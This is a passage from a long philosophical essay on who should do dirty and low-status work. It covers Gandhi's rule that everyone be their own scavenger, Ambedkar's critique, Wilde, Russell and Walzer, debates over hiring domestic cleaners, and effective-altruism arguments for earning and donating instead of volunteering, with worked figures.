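Gandhi applied the doctrine most directly to low-status work in his rule that "Every one must be his own scavenger." In India scavenging included removing human waste from latrines, and it fell to Untouchables, people whom other Hindus considered polluting. Gandhi thought there must be something radically wrong with a society that left the job to a separate class. He wanted children to grow up thinking they were all scavengers, and he thought adults should begin their bread labour with scavenging because it would teach them human equality.

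This is a good argument for a general rule, because if everybody cleans latrines, the work cannot mark anyone as inferior. It gives one person much less reason to act alone, since a single lawyer who cleans her own latrine does not reduce the stigma. Gandhi was an exception because millions of people noticed what he did. An hour he spent cleaning latrines may well have done more good than an hour in court, and a utilitarian can accept this without thinking that other lawyers should copy him.

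### Why should a poet dig?

In February 1947 a questioner put the comparative-advantage objection to Gandhi, in an exchange reprinted in *My Non-violence*, a collection of his writings. The questioner asked why a Rabindranath or a Raman should have to earn his bread by manual labour, and whether this was not "sheer wastage". Rabindranath Tagore had won the Nobel Prize for literature, and C. V. Raman had won it for physics. The questioner also asked why brain workers should not be put on a par with manual workers, since both do useful work.

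Gandhi replied that intellectual work undoubtedly has an important place in life, but he insisted that physical labour is necessary and that no one should be exempt from it. He said it would even improve a person's intellectual work. He ventured that Brahmans, the priestly and learned caste, had worked with their bodies as well as their minds in ancient times. Even if they had not, he said, bodily labour was "a proved necessity at the present time". He ended by referring to Tolstoy's life and to how Tolstoy had made Bondaref's theory famous.

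Only the claim about quality answers the charge of waste. If digging made Tagore a better poet, an hour of it might not be wasted, and a utilitarian would recommend it. But he would then be digging to improve his poems, and a long walk might work just as well. If digging did nothing for the poems, Gandhi could appeal only to the obligation to dig, which the questioner had asked him to justify.

One could defend the obligation on grounds of fairness, since somebody has to do the heavy work and each person excused leaves more for the rest. Gandhi thought that more than nine-tenths of humanity lived by tilling the soil. If the other tenth did an equal share equally well, everyone else's farm work would fall by about 10%. That would help, but it would take up much of the working time of every doctor, teacher and physicist. The better reason for sharing the work is probably its effect on status,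 which may require much less than an equal share.

Gandhi had once asked Tagore for much less. Tagore had attacked what he called the cult of the *charkha*, the spinning wheel that Gandhi wanted Indians to use. In his 1925 reply, which Mani Bhavan reproduces, Gandhi denied that he wanted the poet to give up his muse or the lawyer his brief, and asked only for thirty minutes of spinning a day. Live History India's *Gandhi and Tagore* suggests that he may have changed his mind, because in 1921 he had written more sternly that in wartime the poet lays down his lyre and the lawyer his law reports. Half an hour is a modest request, and about as long as Godwin had thought everyone would need to work. Even so, if the lawyer could sell that half-hour and donate the $50, the money would buy 75 meals every day.

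### What happened in the ashrams

Gandhi tried out his ideas in communities he founded in South Africa and India. In 1910 his friend Hermann Kallenbach, an architect, bought 1,100 acres near Johannesburg for the families of people taking part in Gandhi's campaign against anti-Indian laws. The community was called Tolstoy Farm. The residents had no servants and did all the work themselves, from cooking to clearing away waste, and the teachers did any work they asked their pupils to do. In his history of the ashrams, published by Gandhi Ashram Sevagram, Gandhi wrote that he could remember no quarrels among the Hindus, Muslims, Christians and Parsis who lived there. The farm closed in 1912 and the residents moved to Gandhi's settlement at Phoenix.

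Gandhi founded an ashram devoted to manual labour at Ahmedabad in 1915. Sharma writes in *Gandhi's Teachers* that it began with twenty-five men and women, and that an Untouchable family asked to join within a few months. Gandhi admitted them. According to his autobiography, donations then stopped and the money ran out, until a rich man he had met only once drove up, handed him 13,000 rupees and left. The donor did none of the manual labour, but his gift was enough to keep the ashram going for a year.

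These experiments make it plausible that a small, committed group can share the dirty work for years. They are weak evidence about what would happen in a city, where most people have not volunteered. Much of the testimony also comes from Gandhi himself, and nobody measured whether the residents produced more or less than they would have elsewhere.

To his credit, Gandhi recorded an incident he was later ashamed of. In his house in Durban in 1898, he expected his wife, Kasturba, to help empty the guests' chamber pots, including that of a clerk whose parents were Untouchables. She carried the clerk's pot down in tears. Gandhi demanded that she do it cheerfully, and when she protested, he dragged her to the gate to put her out. He may have been right that he had a duty to empty the pots, but that did not entitle him to impose it on her, let alone to expect her to enjoy it.

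### Wilde and Russell against the praise of labour

Some critics of Gandhi and Tolstoy thought that intellectuals were too valuable to sweep floors, while others denied that sweeping was good for anyone. The Irish playwright Oscar Wilde made the second argument in *The Soul of Man under Socialism* (1891). He wrote that people talked a great deal of nonsense about the dignity of manual labour, and that most such labour was "absolutely degrading". His example was sweeping a slushy street crossing for eight hours in an east wind. Wilde thought it impossible to do this with dignity and "appalling" to do it with joy.

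If dignity means the standing that everyone has, a street sweeper keeps it even in bad weather. Wilde is more convincing that the work is cold, wet and dull, and that praising it doesn't make it any better. He wanted machines to clean the streets, mine the coal and do "all sanitary services", and he wanted the public to own them so that the workers they replaced would not starve. He also rejected making everyone take a turn, calling it childish to deal with the near-slavery of some people by enslaving the whole community.

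Wilde's argument is about how to organise a society, and it does little for a sweeper who needs wages before machines can do the work. He even thought that charity made things worse, because it kept the poor alive without removing the cause of their poverty. A lawyer who agreed with him would neither volunteer at a soup kitchen nor donate to one, and would presumably spend her time on politics.

Wilde was condescending too. He wrote that the poor had no grace of manner or charm of speech, and that the virtuous poor must be "extraordinarily stupid" to accept their position. He was partly trying to shock, and he blamed poverty rather than the people in it. But he thought the poor never understood their own suffering until somebody else explained it to them.

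Like Wilde, the philosopher Bertrand Russell disliked the gospel of work, but he was more interested in who preached it. In *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), he divides work into moving matter about, which is unpleasant and badly paid, and telling other people to do so, which is pleasant and well paid. He argues that the rich have preached the dignity of labour for thousands of years to keep the poor contented, "while taking care themselves to remain undignified in this respect". He compares this to men consoling women for their lack of power by telling them they were saintlier than men.

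The praise of labour might still be true, whatever the motives of the people who offer it. Russell makes a separate argument against it, that moving matter is a means to living and never the point of life. He said he had never heard a working man claim to enjoy his toil more than his leisure. This is weak evidence, coming from the grandson of an earl, but he did at least try to consider what workers think.

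Russell did accept a limited duty to work. He thought that because labour is mostly disagreeable, it is unjust to consume more than you produce, but that you can repay the debt with services, as a doctor does. The lawyer can therefore meet this duty without doing any cleaning. For society as a whole, Russell proposed a four-hour working day. He imagined an invention that lets the same workers make twice as many pins when the world already has all the pins it wants. They could all work half as long, but in practice, he said, half of them lose their jobs and the other half work as long as ever. His proposal would reduce everyone's share of dull work without requiring a decision about whether poets should do manual labour.

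### Ambedkar's charge

B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into an Untouchable caste, had more direct experience of the subject than any of these writers. He took doctorates in economics in New York and London and became the Untouchables' most prominent leader. In *What Congress and Gandhi Have Done to the Untouchables* (1945), he quotes a speech in which Gandhi told a conference of Untouchables that he loved scavenging. Gandhi said that an eighteen-year-old Brahman in his ashram was doing the scavenger's work to teach the ashram's scavenger cleanliness. He told his audience that they were "cleaning Hindu Society".

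Ambedkar called this kind of preaching "an outrage and a cruel joke on the helpless classes". His main argument is that in India a man was a scavenger because of his birth, whether or not he did any scavenging. The Brahman boy could empty latrines all day without suffering the penalties of a born scavenger, and he could also stop. So his example did not show that the work was no disgrace, and telling scavengers that it was noble encouraged them to accept something they had good reason to resent. Ambedkar wrote that he would have understood the praise if Gandhi had used it to persuade the people who refused to do the job.

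Gandhi had tried to persuade them. His rule that everyone should be their own scavenger applied to Brahmans as much as to anyone, so Ambedkar was unfair to say that Gandhi preached scavenging only to Untouchables. That does not excuse the speech, because Untouchables were the one audience that did not need persuading to clean latrines. Gandhi himself held that bread labour brings contentment only when people take it up willingly, and that compulsory bread labour is "a state of slavery". By that standard, the boy deserved congratulation because he had chosen the work, but the scavenger had not chosen it and needed another job.

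Gandhi's views on caste made it harder for scavengers to get other work. Ambedkar quotes statements from the 1920s in which Gandhi says that people may learn any skill they like but must earn their living by their forefathers' occupation. Gandhi later turned against caste as it existed, but he continued to defend an idealised version of hereditary callings. That idea is hard to reconcile with his rule about latrines, because if everyone removes their own waste, scavengers have no hereditary occupation left and would need the freedom to enter any other.

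Ambedkar's remedy was close to Wilde's and Russell's. He believed that people need leisure to develop their minds and that a democracy has to provide it for everyone, so he wanted "machinery, and more machinery". He thought Gandhi's simple life would leave most people toiling for a pittance.

Saying that a cook's time is worth little shows obvious contempt for low-status work. Gandhi sincerely admired such work, but his speech was also condescending. He praised his listeners when they needed a way out, and he assumed that a boy from a higher caste should teach a scavenger his trade. The lawyer in the soup kitchen would make a similar mistake if she served beside the cook for an evening, told him how noble his work was, and returned to her office in the morning, leaving him with the same job at the same pay.

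## Hiring others to clean: Walzer, feminist philosophers and their opponents since 1983

Gandhi wanted people to clean up after themselves because he thought they would otherwise look down on whoever did it for them. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer took up the same problem in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He asked who should do the necessary dirty work in a democracy, where all citizens are officially equal.

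### Walzer on hard work

Walzer's general theory is that different goods should go to people for different reasons. Medical care should go to those who need it, for instance, and money should not buy political power. He can accept that some people are much richer than others, provided they can't use their money to gain advantages where it doesn't belong.

Hard work is difficult to fit into this theory because nobody wants it. Walzer uses the term for jobs that people would not choose if they had better alternatives, so a surgeon's twelve-hour day does not count. *Spheres of Justice #8* (2019), a blogger's summary of the chapter, says that such work usually comes with poverty, insecurity, ill health, danger or dishonour. Walzer calls it a "negative good", a burden that a society has to distribute as it distributes benefits.

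Walzer describes how societies usually assign the worst jobs as "negative people for a negative good", a phrase the philosopher Celentano quotes in a thesis on justice and work. Societies have given these jobs to slaves, foreigners and guest workers, or to citizens whom they treated as outsiders, such as India's Untouchables and Black Americans after emancipation. Walzer argues that no race, sex or caste qualifies for this work, so everyone must be ready to do some of it at some time.

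An economist might answer that some people do qualify, because they give up least by doing the work. But if Mill was right about who takes the most revolting jobs, these are mostly the people with the worst alternatives, who are roughly the people on Walzer's list. Having no better option doesn't make someone deserve to clean drains. A utilitarian can agree, because utilitarians want the drains cleaned with the least loss of well-being and needn't think anyone deserves the job. They should, however, count a harm that wages don't reflect. Walzer thought the harm of hard work spreads, so that the people who do it end up poor, despised and politically weak.

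Walzer took seriously the idea of making everyone share the dirty work. Rousseau had preferred labour service to taxes, but in his time road-building fell on the poorest, while nobles and the bourgeoisie were exempt. Walzer considered a fairer version, in which the state would conscript all citizens for hard work, as it conscripts soldiers in wartime. He found this attractive but thought that sharing all the dirty work would require extraordinary state control and disrupt every other kind of work.

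Walzer settled for "partial and symbolic sharing", which he hoped would break the link between dirty work and disrespect. People would clean their own homes, schools and workplaces, and perhaps do some national service. Those who did hard work for a living would get more money or free time, or would combine that work with managing the business. In *Sharing Burdensome Work*, Kandiyali has since defended the compulsory sharing that Walzer rejected.

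Celentano objects that Walzer worries about tyranny by the state and overlooks a tyranny that already exists, since people who can get only hard work have very little control over their lives. The criticism is fair, but it supports giving those people other options at least as much as it supports conscripting everyone else.

Ambedkar's objection to the Brahman boy who cleaned latrines also applies to the symbolic part of Walzer's proposal. A judge who sweeps the courthouse steps once a year can go back to being a judge, and everyone knows it. If all the judges swept every week, they might treat the regular sweeper differently, but Walzer offers little evidence that they would. His proposals on pay, free time and control of the workplace would help the sweeper even if the judges' attitudes stayed the same.

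Walzer was stricter about guest workers. He thought a democracy that wants foreigners to do its unpleasant jobs must offer them a path to citizenship. If it refuses, its own citizens must find a way to get the jobs done. Celentano doubts that citizenship is enough, because women and racial minorities often get the worst jobs in countries where they are already full citizens.

### A kibbutz and a garbage cooperative

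One of Walzer's examples of sharing is the kibbutz, a Jewish collective community whose members divided the work among themselves. Sharing worked less well for housework. According to Celentano, women did it for a year at a time and men for two or three months. If there were as many men as women and their turns came round equally often, women did between 80% and 86% of the housework.

Walzer did not think this was a problem, because the members had freely chosen the arrangement. Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, criticised him for paying too little attention to how men and women divide hard work. She seems right about this case, since Walzer had said that neither sex qualifies for such work. And if free choice justifies a year in the kibbutz kitchen, it also seems to justify a cleaner's decision to take a job at $20 an hour, a conclusion Walzer did not want.

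His other main example is a group of garbage collectors in San Francisco. They began in 1920 as a workers' cooperative with 92 equal partners, according to the Kirkus Reviews notice of *The San Francisco Scavengers* by the sociologist Stewart Perry, who observed them for more than ten years. In *Good Job*, Perry and Russell report that many of the collectors could readily say what was good about the work. They did not necessarily mention the pay first, although it was good even by national standards. A collector could come to follow the lives of the people on his route as others follow a soap opera.

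San Francisco's garbage was presumably as dirty as any other city's, so the low pay and low standing that usually come with collecting garbage are not inevitable. Worker ownership also lasted. *Recology*, a profile of a company that grew out of the city's early scavenger firms, describes the company as entirely owned by its employees. Still, this is one trade in one city with mild weather, and workers who hated the job could leave before a sociologist interviewed them.

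A cooperative also helps only the people it admits. Walzer wanted members to choose newcomers, and saw nothing wrong with a successful factory that turned out to be run largely by Italians or Mormons. Celentano objects that hiring through family and friends shuts out people without the right connections. Once a dirty job becomes a good one, the people who used to get it because nobody else wanted it may find it harder to get. Home cleaners would also find it harder to organise than men who share a depot and a fleet of trucks, because they mostly work alone in other people's houses.

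### Is the relationship itself wrong?

Walzer thought worse of domestic service than of collecting garbage. He called domestic service a "little tyranny" and wrote that "in the world of citizens, personal service is demeaning". He wanted members of a household to share the housework. He also disapproved of daycare because he thought it would lead to a great loss of love. Celentano and Okin both consider this view unjustified.

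The American writer Barbara Ehrenreich, who had worked undercover in low-paid jobs, put the objection more personally. In *Maids*, the economist Paul Segal (2023) quotes her as saying that she found the idea of employing a cleaner "repugnant", because it was not the kind of relationship she wanted to have with another human being. If the relationship itself is the problem, higher pay will not solve it.

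Segal cites a study by the sociologist Judith Rollins in which all the American domestic workers she interviewed agreed that their employers liked deference and outward signs of subservience. One of Segal's readers remembered a girlfriend who had worked as a maid in a rich suburb of Los Angeles. The family kept telling her she was like one of them, but she said she scrubbed the toilets like a mother and had to obey like a child.

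These employers failed to give their maids recognition respect, which everyone is owed as an equal. But a maid can clean a floor without deferring to her employer, so deference is not obviously part of the job. Another reader, who grew up Amish-Mennonite, described a community in which maids are usually teenagers who help mothers with small children. A girl might work for a woman who was once a maid for the girl's own mother. He wrote that being a maid there has no class aspect. It probably matters a great deal that everyone expects the maid to have a household like her employer's in a few years.

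In *Is It Wrong To Pay For Housework?* (2002), the Australian political economist Gabrielle Meagher examined arguments that paying for housework compromises the moral integrity of the buyer, the seller or both. She concluded that none of them is an adequate reason not to pay for it, and that the better remedy for injustice in jobs like cleaning is to pursue justice for the women who do them.

Her view fits another of Segal's readers' account of his two grandmothers, both Black domestic workers in the American South. One worked for a white family in Alabama under segregation, when few other occupations were open to her, and spent most of her waking hours on their needs at the expense of her own home. The other kept house for Catholic priests from nine to five and was always home in time to cook dinner. He says that she and his mother, who later took over the job, both found it dignified. They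 did much the same work as the grandmother in Alabama, but with fixed hours and more considerate employers.

Joan Tronto (2002) took a less comfortable view in the same journal that year. In *The “Nanny” Question in Feminism*, she pointed out that feminists had opened the professions to women, which led to two-career upper-middle-class households, some of which hire servants to look after the children. She argued that if this is unjust and increases inequality, it is a moral problem for any feminist who cares about social justice. Segal mentions a Brazilian film, *Que Horas Ela Volta?*, about a nanny who has left her own daughter behind to raise her employers' son. The nanny and the boy are closer to each other than to their own families.

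Meagher and Tronto disagree less than they seem to, since both want justice for the workers and Tronto's conclusion depends on the practice being unjust. It is harder to say what a household should do while the injustice continues. As with the cook, doing the work oneself doesn't help the cleaner and only costs her the wages. Ehrenreich can still decline to be an employer, as someone may decline to be a landlord.

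### Laundries and restaurants

Many people send their shirts to a laundry but would feel awkward about having a maid. One of Segal's readers asked why having someone iron his shirts in his house should be inegalitarian when having them ironed at the dry cleaner's is egalitarian. He suspected that people like Ehrenreich avoid unequal relationships mainly by having a company enter into them instead. He added that restaurant cooks and garment workers are not known for having good working conditions.

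Mahalah Mullins makes a similar argument in *Life's a Chore* (2022). We are less troubled when somebody cleans the toilets at our office, or does repetitive factory work to make a toilet, than when somebody cleans our toilet at home. A cleaner sees our private mess, but that can't be the problem, since a plumber gets just as close to it. Mullins concludes that there is nothing especially wrong with paying for housework.

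Another reader replied that a full-time servant depends on one family in a way that a laundry worker does not depend on one customer. He also pointed out that full-time servants cannot be common in an equal society. If everyone earned the same, a household with one income would have to spend all of it to employ a maid for forty hours a week, while three hours of cleaning a week would cost only 7.5% of that income.

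This is a good reason to treat a weekly cleaner differently from a live-in maid, but inequality often matters to the weekly arrangement too. Suppose you earn the same hourly wage as your cleaner and pay 40% of it in tax. You would have to work five extra hours to pay for three hours of cleaning, so you would hire one only if you hated cleaning or were very slow at it. A cleaner in your flat can't save labour the way a laundry does by washing many households' sheets at once. People hire cleaners largely because they earn more than cleaners do.

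Another reader thought the comparison with laundries could lead to the opposite conclusion. People defend domestic service by saying it is like ordinary wage labour. But if domestic service is objectionable, the same comparison could show that there is something wrong with ordinary wage labour. Either way, it is hard to justify avoiding cleaners while eating in restaurants every week.

### What it costs to employ someone

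Segal thinks the answer depends largely on how unequal a society is. A Mexican friend of his, also an academic, could employ a full-time maid for about 20% of his take-home pay. Segal, in a comparable job in Britain, would have had to spend a little over 40% of his salary. The friend therefore earned about five times as much as his maid, while Segal would have earned less than two and a half times as much as his. These are two people's salaries, not national averages, but they show why full-time maids are common among professionals in Mexico and rare in Britain.

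The Mexican maid was also better paid than nearly 90% of Mexican workers, so an employer could sincerely say that he paid well. Yet her whole working week cost him only a fifth of his income. A wage can be far above the worker's alternatives and still be a small expense for the employer. This fits Sen's point that people may divide the gains from cooperation unfairly even when everyone benefits.

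Segal and his colleague Marion Lieutaud compared the fairly small number of countries with data on paid housework and found the highest share in Belgium, where 22% of households pay for some domestic work. One might have expected it to be most common in countries like Mexico. In Britain, about one in ten households pays for a cleaner. The Belgian buyers come from all income levels, including about a tenth of the poorest 10% of households, and on average they buy no more than a few hours a week.

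This is partly because the Belgian government heavily subsidises domestic work, so households pay much less than workers receive. Segal asks whether this could be a moderately egalitarian form of domestic service. It is at least good evidence that paid cleaning can be common without extreme inequality. A cleaner with ten clients can also afford to lose a rude one, which the grandmother in Alabama could not.

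The Belgian example calls for some caution. The figure of 22% counts the people who buy the help, and they could be very satisfied with an arrangement that is hard on the cleaners' backs. The poorest households are also less than half as likely as the average household to buy it, so much of the subsidy goes to people who are better off. If a cleaner receives $20 an hour and the household pays $10, taxpayers, including some who clean their own homes, pay the other $10. The work therefore costs society more than the household pays, though the subsidy may still be worth having if it gives cleaners secure jobs.

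### How employers talk about their cleaners

Ehrenreich objected to how the relationship makes people regard each other, and there is some evidence on that. In *Sensing the (in)visible*, Orgad and Higgins (2021) analysed 7,569 posts about domestic cleaners from 36 threads on Mumsnet, Britain's largest parenting website, between March 2018 and March 2020. Most of the posters employed a cleaner or were thinking of hiring one. Only 165 posts, about 2%, came from people who said they were cleaners.

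Many employers were grateful. They called their cleaners "life savers", "gold dust" and "fairies", and were distressed when one had to cancel. But in 26 of the 36 threads, people played down the skill or effort that cleaning takes. One described it as pushing a vacuum cleaner around and flicking a duster. The cleaners described the work in more detail, including scrubbing dried urine off walls and clearing gunk from plugholes.

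Both praise and criticism were mostly about the cleaner's character. A good cleaner was "lovely" or "loyal", and a bad one was "lazy", "greedy" or a "liar". Insults like these were almost four times as common as descriptions of poor cleaning. An employer who calls a cleaner a moron, rather than complaining that the bath is still dirty, is judging the person instead of the work, though it is reasonable to care about the honesty of someone who has your keys.

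The employers also disagreed about fairly basic matters. One complained that her cleaner wanted the heating on. Several people debated what temperature a house should be. Some suggested that the cleaner would not feel cold if she worked harder, but another replied that she was cold. A cleaner reported that at least two clients resented her taking two weeks off. After reading how other employers behaved, she decided to raise her prices.

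Orgad and Higgins found only 124 posts, less than 2%, that explicitly criticised inequalities of power. Of these, 27 mentioned gender, although nearly all the cleaners and the people discussing them were women. When posters objected to bad treatment, they usually blamed a mean employer, and very few said that the government had any responsibility for cleaners who lost work during the first Covid-19 lockdown. This is a problem for Meagher's remedy, which depends on people seeing cleaners' conditions as a matter of justice rather than kindness.

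The study probably overstates how much contempt there is. It included only threads with more than 100 replies, mostly from a forum where people ask whether they are being unreasonable, and an employer who gets on well with her cleaner has little reason to post there. The study also has no comparison group. People who do all their own cleaning might be just as rude about cleaners, or ruder, so we can't tell from the posts whether employing someone causes the contempt.

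### When is it worth paying someone to clean?

People in effective altruism sometimes recommend hiring a cleaner, arguing that if your working time does a lot of good, you should buy more of it. Suppose the lawyer earns $100 an hour and spends three hours a week cleaning her flat. A cleaner would do it equally fast for $20 an hour, or $60 a week. The table shows how much more she could donate each week if she hired the cleaner, depending on how many of the three hours she then spent on paid work.

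| Freed hours spent on paid work | Change in donations, ignoring tax | Change in donations, with 40% tax on her pay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +$240 | +$120 |
| 2 | +$140 | +$60 |
| 1 | +$40 | $0 |
| 0 | −$60 | −$60 |

At the soup kitchen's rate of 30 meals for $20, the best case provides 360 more meals a week and the worst case provides 90 fewer. Tax relief on donations would improve the last column somewhat. Hiring the cleaner increases her donations only if the share of the freed time she spends on paid work exceeds the cleaner's hourly rate divided by her own after-tax rate. For the lawyer, that threshold is 20/60, or a third. For a nurse who takes home $25 an hour, it is 80%. For anyone who takes home less than $20 an hour, hiring the cleaner never increases donations unless the cleaner is faster.

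The argument works for high earners who actually work the extra hours, but many people don't. Some have a fixed salary, and others can concentrate for only so many hours a day. For people who can't concentrate for longer, an hour of sweeping may be a rest from thinking, and if they skip it they will need to rest in some other way. Someone who works mainly to deadlines may work more slowly on Monday if a cleaner will free up time on Tuesday. It would be sensible to hire a cleaner for a month and count the extra hours worked.

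If the lawyer spends the three hours watching television, a utilitarian should count her enjoyment, but it is unlikely to be worth more than 90 meals for hungry people. A strict utilitarian may therefore object to her hiring a cleaner more strongly than Walzer would. The objection applies equally to a $60 dinner, because it concerns how she uses the money rather than the cleaning.

Defenders of hiring a cleaner also say, correctly, that the cleaner gains. One of Segal's readers, who with his wife works at least sixty hours a week, pays $25 an hour for four or five hours of help. His cleaner looks after a sick grandmother and has school-age children, so she could hardly take an ordinary hourly job, and she has told him that the flexibility and the money make a big difference. This is the employer's account, but it is plausible. The cleaner's gain does not settle what the lawyer should do,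 because if she gives the $60 to the soup kitchen, the cook gets three hours of paid work instead. The lawyer would have to compare how much the cleaner and the cook need the paid work.

### Mullins on the value of chores

Mullins thinks the calculation is wrong to treat an hour of cleaning as worth nothing to the person who does it. She starts from Aristotle, who ranked menial household tasks below making things, politics and contemplation, and could leave those tasks to slaves. A modern follower who rejects slavery but keeps the ranking will conclude that busy people should pay to avoid chores whenever they can. Mullins argues that chores, in moderation, belong in a well-rounded life.

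She gives several reasons. Chores can teach discipline and modesty, and they are a change from office work that is skilled but monotonous. Putting out an elderly neighbour's bins creates ties of obligation, which weaken when everyone hires someone through an app instead. Cleaning your own toilet may make you more sympathetic to people who clean toilets for a living. Chores also need so little attention that they leave you free to think about other things, such as Aristotle, in a way that answering emails does not.

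The example of the neighbour's bins is persuasive, since much of the value is in one person doing it for another without pay. The claim about sympathy is plausible, but Mullins offers no direct evidence for it, and most of the employers on Mumsnet presumably do some cleaning themselves between their cleaners' visits. A walk would be as good for contemplation, though people who feel guilty about taking one may find washing up easier to justify.

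Even if Mullins is right about all of this, it is seldom a reason to do without a weekly cleaner. She cites figures showing that in 2016 the typical Australian did between 5 and 14 hours of unpaid domestic work a week. Someone at the top of that range who hires a cleaner for three hours still does eleven hours of chores, and can learn modesty from those. It would be different for someone who pays others to do all the cooking, cleaning and shopping, but Mullins concludes only that we should not outsource too much.

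Her argument has more serious implications for the cleaner. Mullins accepts that an hour or so of varied housework a day does no harm, but says that scrubbing toilets for ten hours a day before cleaning one's own home might prevent a person from flourishing and so be an injustice. If the lawyer cleaned her own flat, the cleaner would scrub for three fewer hours but have $60 less to live on. If the lawyer instead paid her more, the cleaner could work fewer hours without losing income.

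## The case for earning and donating instead of serving, from 2009

In the eighteenth century John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told his followers to "gain all you can, save all you can, give all you can". He added that they should not hurt themselves or their neighbours in the process. In *Earning to give*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours counts him as a forerunner of people who choose well-paid work in order to donate.

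Two modern philosophers had made related arguments earlier. In 1972 Peter Singer argued that if you ought to ruin your clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, you ought also to give up luxuries to save people from famine abroad. His argument was mainly about the money people already have. In 1996 Peter Unger went further, suggesting that academics who could earn far more in business might be morally required to switch and donate most of the difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky added the example of the soup kitchen, which he used in *Money* to argue against volunteering.

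### Yudkowsky's premises

Yudkowsky starts from the idea that a sensible person who could achieve more of what they want by moving an hour or a dollar from one project to another would move it, and would keep going until no move helped. The last dollar would then achieve as much on one project as on any other, so the person could measure everything they think worth doing in a single currency. He says that in our society this currency is money, and that it measures how much society cares about something.

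The claim about society is much too strong. A society's spending on soup depends on who has money as well as on who cares, and the people who care most about a soup kitchen may be those who need it and have little to spend. Yudkowsky is more convincing about individuals. He says that if you would spend $5 on a burrito but not on some cause, you care less about the cause than about the burrito. He allows that frugal people spend less on everything, so he compares only what the same person spends on different things.

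Yudkowsky's case for donating depends on his next premise rather than on the points above. He argues that people get far more done when they specialise and trade. Even someone who hates spending money buys beef instead of raising cattle, and Yudkowsky thinks we forget this only when the goal is charitable. He writes that using money to employ full-time specialists is "what grownups do".

The comparison with beef assumes that a volunteer wants only the result. But she may also like meeting the people she feeds, just as some people grow tomatoes that cost them more than the ones in the shop because they like gardening. A utilitarian has no objection to gardening, but if the lawyer's hour in the kitchen feeds fewer people than her donation would, some people go without food so that she can enjoy volunteering.

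Yudkowsky also answers the complaint that someone who gives "mere money" does not care enough to get involved. He argues that a donation is all the hours spent earning the money, not the moment of writing the cheque. The lawyer who donates an hour's pay has in effect spent that hour working for the kitchen as a lawyer. Yudkowsky suspects that giving money hurts more than giving time because people can watch their bank balance fall but can't see how many hours they have left to live.

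### His exceptions

Yudkowsky makes exceptions. People who cannot find enough paid work may do better to volunteer. A lawyer may also give legal work to a kitchen that needs it, provided she sets aside a large block of time and treats it as a priority. He dismisses an hour of free legal advice that she keeps postponing and spreads over three weeks.

He also accepts that the lawyer may need an hour in the kitchen to remind herself why she donates. He asks only that she also donate her pay from some of her office hours, and suggests she could think of the cheque as buying the right to volunteer.

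This last exception could cover many volunteers. Suppose the lawyer has five hours a month for helping people. If she donates the pay from all five, she provides 750 meals. If she cooks for one hour and donates the pay from the other four, she provides 640. The hour of cooking is worthwhile if, without it, she would lose heart and her donations would fall by more than about 15%. That depends on her psychology, which she can judge better than an economist can.

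### Kaufman's donated goods and Alexander's beach

In *Donate Money, Not Time or Stuff* (2011), Jeff Kaufman, a programmer in Boston, repeated Yudkowsky's argument and extended it to second-hand goods. Donated goods are often unsuitable or in the wrong place, and aid workers have limited room to store and move them. Like Yudkowsky, he made an exception for professional services that a charity would otherwise have to buy, because the volunteer saves the charity some of the overhead of hiring.

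The blogger Scott Alexander had written a more dramatic version in 2010. In it, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour takes an hour off to pick up litter on a beach. If she had worked that hour, she could have paid a hundred people $10 each to pick up litter, and the beach would have been a hundred times cleaner. Alexander adds that if she wanted to help people in general, the $1,000 could have saved two lives from malaria. The estimate he used, $500 a life, turned out to be far too low. In 2022 Kaufman used about $5,000. At that figure, $1,000 saves a fifth of a life.

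Alexander makes two separate arguments. The argument about the hundred litter-pickers compares doing a job with paying others to do it. The argument about malaria compares one cause with another, and it counts as much against paying the hundred people as against joining them. Someone who accepts it should not hire cooks for a soup kitchen in a rich city either, unless the meals do more good than anything else the money could buy. If the money goes elsewhere, the cook loses the wages that made the original advice seem generous to him, but people at much greater risk gain.

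Alexander also thought that volunteers often want the warm feeling of having helped, which he called a concern with seeming good, even if only to oneself. He did not object to people buying that feeling, as they might buy a cinema ticket. This is a little harsh on volunteers, who may never have compared volunteering with donating. But his argument does not depend on their motives, since even a perfectly unselfish lawyer would clear less litter from the beach by volunteering than by working those hours and donating the pay to hire others.

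### Replaceability

All these versions assume that nobody else would have cooked the lawyer's 40 meals an hour. Suppose instead that another volunteer would take her shift and cook 30 an hour. Her hour then adds only 10 meals, and she would have to cook more than 180 an hour, instead of 150, to do better than her donation.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who founded 80,000 Hours with Benjamin Todd in 2011, applies this idea to whole careers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). His example is Sophie, a graduate who can either work for a charity for $50,000 a year or take a job that pays $150,000 and donate $100,000 of it. She would have $50,000 to live on either way.

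His argument amounts to a simple sum:

G = D + (W − R) − H

G is the good she does by choosing a career. D is the good her donations do, W is the good she does directly in the job, R is the good her replacement would have done in it, and H is any harm she causes through it. Strictly, one should subtract from D whatever her replacement would have donated, but MacAskill thinks most people in lucrative jobs donate very little.

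MacAskill imagines that Sophie would save ten lives a week at the charity and the next candidate would save nine. In the charity job, D and H are zero and W − R is one, so she makes a difference of one life a week. In the other job, her $100,000 pays for two more charity workers. If each saves nine lives a week, she makes a difference of eighteen lives a week, assuming the job itself does neither good nor harm.

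The numbers are only illustrative. Saving ten lives a week on a salary of $50,000 comes to less than $100 a life, about a fiftieth of Kaufman's figure of $5,000. At his figure, Sophie's donation would save twenty people a year. But the example gives a useful rule. If her donation would pay for two workers as good as her replacement, she should take the charity job only if she is more than three times as good as they are. A few people may well be that much better at research or management, for instance, but it is hard to be that much better at serving soup.

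### Is donating forty times better?

MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity, and he calls this conservative. He assumes that she can fund two workers, that their charity is ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she would have done there would have happened without her. The first two assumptions give a factor of 20, and the third doubles it.

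Most of this comes from the factor of ten, which reflects his point that a donor can choose any charity in the world, while an employee needs one that will hire her. He cites an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. But some graduates can get a job at an excellent charity. The table shows how the result changes, with the output of one worker at an ordinary charity counted as 1.

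| Assumptions | Good done in the charity job | Good done by donating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's guess | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| She could work for the better charity herself | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| The same, but the people she pays for are half as good as she is | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| The better charity can find nobody else suitable | 10 | 0 | 0 |

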